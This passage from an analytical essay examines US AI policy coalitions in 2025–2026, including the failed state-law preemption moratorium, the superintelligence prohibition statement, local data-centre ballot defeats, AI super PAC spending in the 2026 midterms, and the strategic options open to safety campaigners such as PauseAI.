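| AI safety movement | For | Split: MIRI for, Anthropic against a general pause | Split: some welcome the delay, others think it misses the danger | Mostly against without strong federal rules |

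Almost every camp has some supporters of outside testing, so it is the most promising demand for a broad coalition, though its supporters still have to agree on who does it. Only one camp is united behind preemption. A ban on superintelligence splits more camps than testing does, partly because people who accept the danger disagree about whether a ban would work.

The technology right also depends on a coalition. Chronicles called the technology right's partnership with Trump's populist supporters an "alliance of expedience". Leicht explains that the partnership held together because donors from the technology industry could ask for policies that few other voters cared about, and the rest of the coalition agreed to them. This works for cryptocurrency, but less well for AI as voters connect AI with their jobs and children.

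### The votes on preemption

The House passed the 2025 budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, whose vote against the bill would have defeated it, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children and performers, but abandoned it when critics said the exceptions were too weak. The Senate removed the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it, and states remained free to legislate.

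The opponents had different reasons. Seventeen Republican governors defended the powers of their states, and attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep enforcing consumer protection laws. Tennessee, Blackburn's state, had passed a law in 2024 to stop people using AI to imitate musicians' voices without permission. Nashville's music industry had a commercial reason to defend that law, so the coalition included both a bootlegger and Baptists, in Yandle's terms.

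This was an incompletely theorised agreement on whether to remove one provision from one bill. Senators did not have to agree on what state AI laws should contain. Some had also worked together before. Lawfare notes that Blackburn and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were partners on children's online safety, and that Josh Hawley and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar agreed on competition law.

The ban failed again later in 2025. Technology and AI companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of that year, according to Quartz. In 2026, a draft bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte again united unions, civil liberties groups and AI safety campaigners against preemption. The Anti-Corn Law League likewise regrouped when the threat it opposed returned.

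Passing a law is harder because its supporters have to agree on a text. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported in June that both parties wanted Congress to set more rules, but the bills had stalled. "More rules" is general enough that a Republican who wants tests for bioweapons and a Democrat who wants limits on automated hiring can both agree to it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

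In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry also signed.

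The preamble lists worries including economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and dignity, risks to national security, and extinction. A trade unionist, a civil libertarian and an admiral could each find a reason to sign without accepting the others'.

Unlike the Senate vote, the statement was an agreement on an abstract formula. It does not specify how to recognise a system that is becoming superintelligent, who would declare a scientific consensus or what would happen to a country that refused to comply. Dean Ball objected that nobody could turn it into policy. That is too strong, since legislators often start from a broad aim and write the details later, but the signatories would probably disagree on those details. Bannon, for example, wants American sovereignty, and an effective ban would require foreign inspectors.

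The Sanders–Casar bill had to specify many of these details, including definitions, computing thresholds and prison terms. Casar now hopes to attract Republicans with a narrower bill, which suggests that support from conservative broadcasters was not enough to win Republican votes for a full ban.

Yandle's theory explains the statement poorly. The leading laboratories are the companies best placed to gain from regulation, but a ban would stop them from building the product they are racing to develop. The statement made it harder for opponents to dismiss the fear of superintelligence as belonging to one party. But signing requires very little of a public figure, so a signature is weak evidence that someone will campaign for a law or accept its drawbacks.

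### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 results went against the industry. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) bases its count on figures from Ballotpedia and CNBC, and Gage's guide gives the same count. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Times Republican, 2026) gives a lower figure of 33, which covers measures that had passed or were ahead late on election night.

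In the one exception, residents of Harwood, North Dakota, rejected an additional review of industrial projects, including data centres, rather than approving a data centre itself. Some of the industry's defeats also had limited legal force. Nearly 80% of voters in Joliet, Illinois, opposed AI data centres, but Miller (2026), in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*, notes that the vote was advisory. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, therefore overstates the results by writing that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned construction or halted every planned facility.

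These towns were not a random sample of America. Ohio towns held 21 of the votes, and more than half of the measures were started by citizens who cared enough to organise. But in an NBC exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, so opposition extended beyond the towns that voted.

Opponents of data centres had many reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs and local control. Mahoney describes Black environmental groups that saw data centres as another case of industry polluting their neighbourhoods. An organiser in northern Florida told him that people brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door.

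A voter who wants cheaper electricity and a neighbour who fears superintelligence could both vote against the same data centre. Such a coalition is easy to form but easy to split, because a company that addresses one group's complaint can leave the others without a majority. If the company builds its own power plant, for example, some people who worried about their bills will stop objecting. People who oppose the plant's pollution may object more, and those who fear superintelligence will not care where the electricity comes from.

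Local opposition can also become state policy. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas on a promise to halt data-centre construction until the state had passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Greg Abbott, the Republican she defeated, had already told the state's environmental regulator in September to stop issuing permits. In Piqua, Ohio, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported a data centre for Meta. These politicians lost their jobs over electricity, land and local control at least as much as over AI, so safety campaigners cannot assume that everyone who votes against a data centre opposes superintelligence.

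### What AI money bought in the midterms

Gage's guide reports that AI-focused political committees spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections. Committees close to the technology right spent $27.9 million, while safety groups and left-wing populists together spent $44.4 million. The figures come from a tracker that draws on Federal Election Commission filings several times a day, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*.

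Several of the guide's claims need qualification:

| Gage's figure | What other reports add |
|---|---|
| $72.3 million in total spending | Another tracker counts $79 million |
| $3.2 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina, according to filings | Other counts are nearly $4.1 million and $4.8 million |
| Leading the Future lost all three competitive general elections it entered | One report places its money for Laurie Buckhout in the primary |
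| Populist groups defeated 11 of 11 targets | They had 10 different targets, because both groups opposed Jon Husted |

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports the $79 million figure, which comes from a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. The two trackers probably classify some groups differently. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) is the source of the qualification about Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican.

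Filings are also incomplete. Leading the Future, the main network of the technology right, has an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the network sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

None of these differences changes the main result, that Leading the Future did badly in close races. Its donors include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group spent more on Graham than on any other candidate in a competitive general election, but Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Most of the group's winners ran in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how such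 seats can inflate a group's record. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Public First, which received $40 million from Anthropic, backed candidates in both parties who wanted stronger AI rules. Gage names four Democrats who won, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in San Francisco. Of the five Republicans she names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Some of the losers were still partial successes for Public First. For example, it spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques of Alabama in his primary, according to White's figures, and he won that race before losing to a Democrat in November.

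Ricketts's victory says little about Public First, which spent $263,000 on his primary, because Fairshake later spent $13.5 million opposing his rival.

### Why the wave hides the effect of money

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so most Republicans in close races were in trouble whoever paid for their advertisements. Suppose a Republican would win by 2 points in an ordinary year, but the national swing takes 6 points off her margin and advertising adds 1. She loses by 3 points instead of 4. The advertising worked, but anyone who looks only at wins and losses will conclude that it failed. Likewise, advertisements that added nothing could look successful because the Democrat they supported won by 4 points.

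Party alone would have predicted eight of the nine Public First results that Gage lists. In Florida's 25th district, where the usual pairing was reversed, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who defeated Scott Singer, the Republican supported by Public First. Across these races, party predicted the winner better than a candidate's position on AI did.

It is hard to compare candidates who received money with similar ones who did not, because political groups choose whom to fund. Their money can look effective if they avoid hopeless candidates, or useless if they rush to help allies who are falling behind.

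Primaries avoid the problem of a national swing between parties. In New York's 12th district, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Despite the larger spending on his side, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's network did not get an opponent of regulation either. In June, Fortune (2026) described this as the only race so far in which the two sides had fought each other. One race cannot show how spending usually affects results.

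The populist groups' record also looks less impressive given the swing to Democrats, since nine of their ten targets were Republicans. The swing cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but that does not mean AI advertising caused it.

### Stay above party, join one side or build a movement?

Public First works with both parties. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and a law that both parties helped write is more likely to survive a change of government. A Republican who supports AI rules can also persuade people who would ignore a Democrat. Stix and Maas make the related argument that officials are more likely to treat experts as a source of knowledge if the experts are united, and as competing interest groups if they are divided.

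The midterms were a setback for this approach, because Public First funded Republican candidates who will not be in Congress to vote for the laws it wants. Some safety campaigners also doubt that moderation wins much cooperation from the industry. They point to California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have applied only to very large models. It mainly required safety plans, audits and protection for whistleblowers, yet several leading companies opposed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. But California passed a lighter law the following year, so the defeat did not end the moderate strategy.

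Joining the Democrats became more attractive after they won Congress. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that opposing AI companies suits Democrats better than Republicans, who would have to break with the technology right. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). When Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate seat, he told supporters, "I do not work for data centers" (Hendrix, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*, 2026).

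A party can put an issue on the agenda and give its members a reason to vote together. But it will choose the version of the issue that wins elections, which in 2026 was often data centres rather than loss of control. President Trump can veto its bills, and if voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, party labels, which swayed the students Geoffrey Cohen studied, could turn Republicans against rules they now support, though this has not happened yet. After the defeat, Trump's first press secretary, Sean Spicer, urged Republicans in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) to write Trump's AI accord into law and win the issue back by 2028. Competition between the parties could produce better rules, or a weak law that lets both claim success.

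The remaining strategy is to organise the public, so that politicians in any party stand to gain or lose from their position on AI. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international treaty to pause the most powerful AI systems until people know how to build them safely and control them democratically. It relies on volunteers, demonstrations and meetings with politicians. In Australia, a politician's staff told a volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. Where that is true, a few determined people can have more influence than one would expect from the polls.

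When people join a group because they dislike AI in general, it creates the same difficulty as a vote against a data centre. A founder of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half its recruits cared much less about extinction than about other complaints. The group accepts them but consistently emphasises extinction when talking to politicians and journalists. This gives it a clear demand, though some recruits may leave if nobody works on the problem that brought them in. A campaign could keep them by adding demands about jobs, electricity and copyright, but each new demand would give someone else a reason to stay away.

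Some critics fear that more skilful politicians or companies will take over the public anger that such a movement creates. An AI company might, for instance, support a treaty that exempts "safety research", join the body that approves the research, and continue much as before while its competitors have to stop. Rules negotiated in private carry the same risk, with fewer outsiders watching. PauseAI's organisers answer that a precise demand, trained local leaders and independence from political parties would make a takeover harder.

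The strategies can support one another if different groups pursue them. A mass movement can make politicians want a law, and a group with good relations with both parties can help write one. The strategies conflict when one organisation tries to pursue them all, because a lobbyist who needs a Republican's vote can't easily lead a demonstration against that Republican. Dividing the work between separate organisations does not fully solve this. PauseAI and PauseAI US have different leaders, but few outsiders will notice, so either group's harshest public statements can drive donors and allies away from the other.
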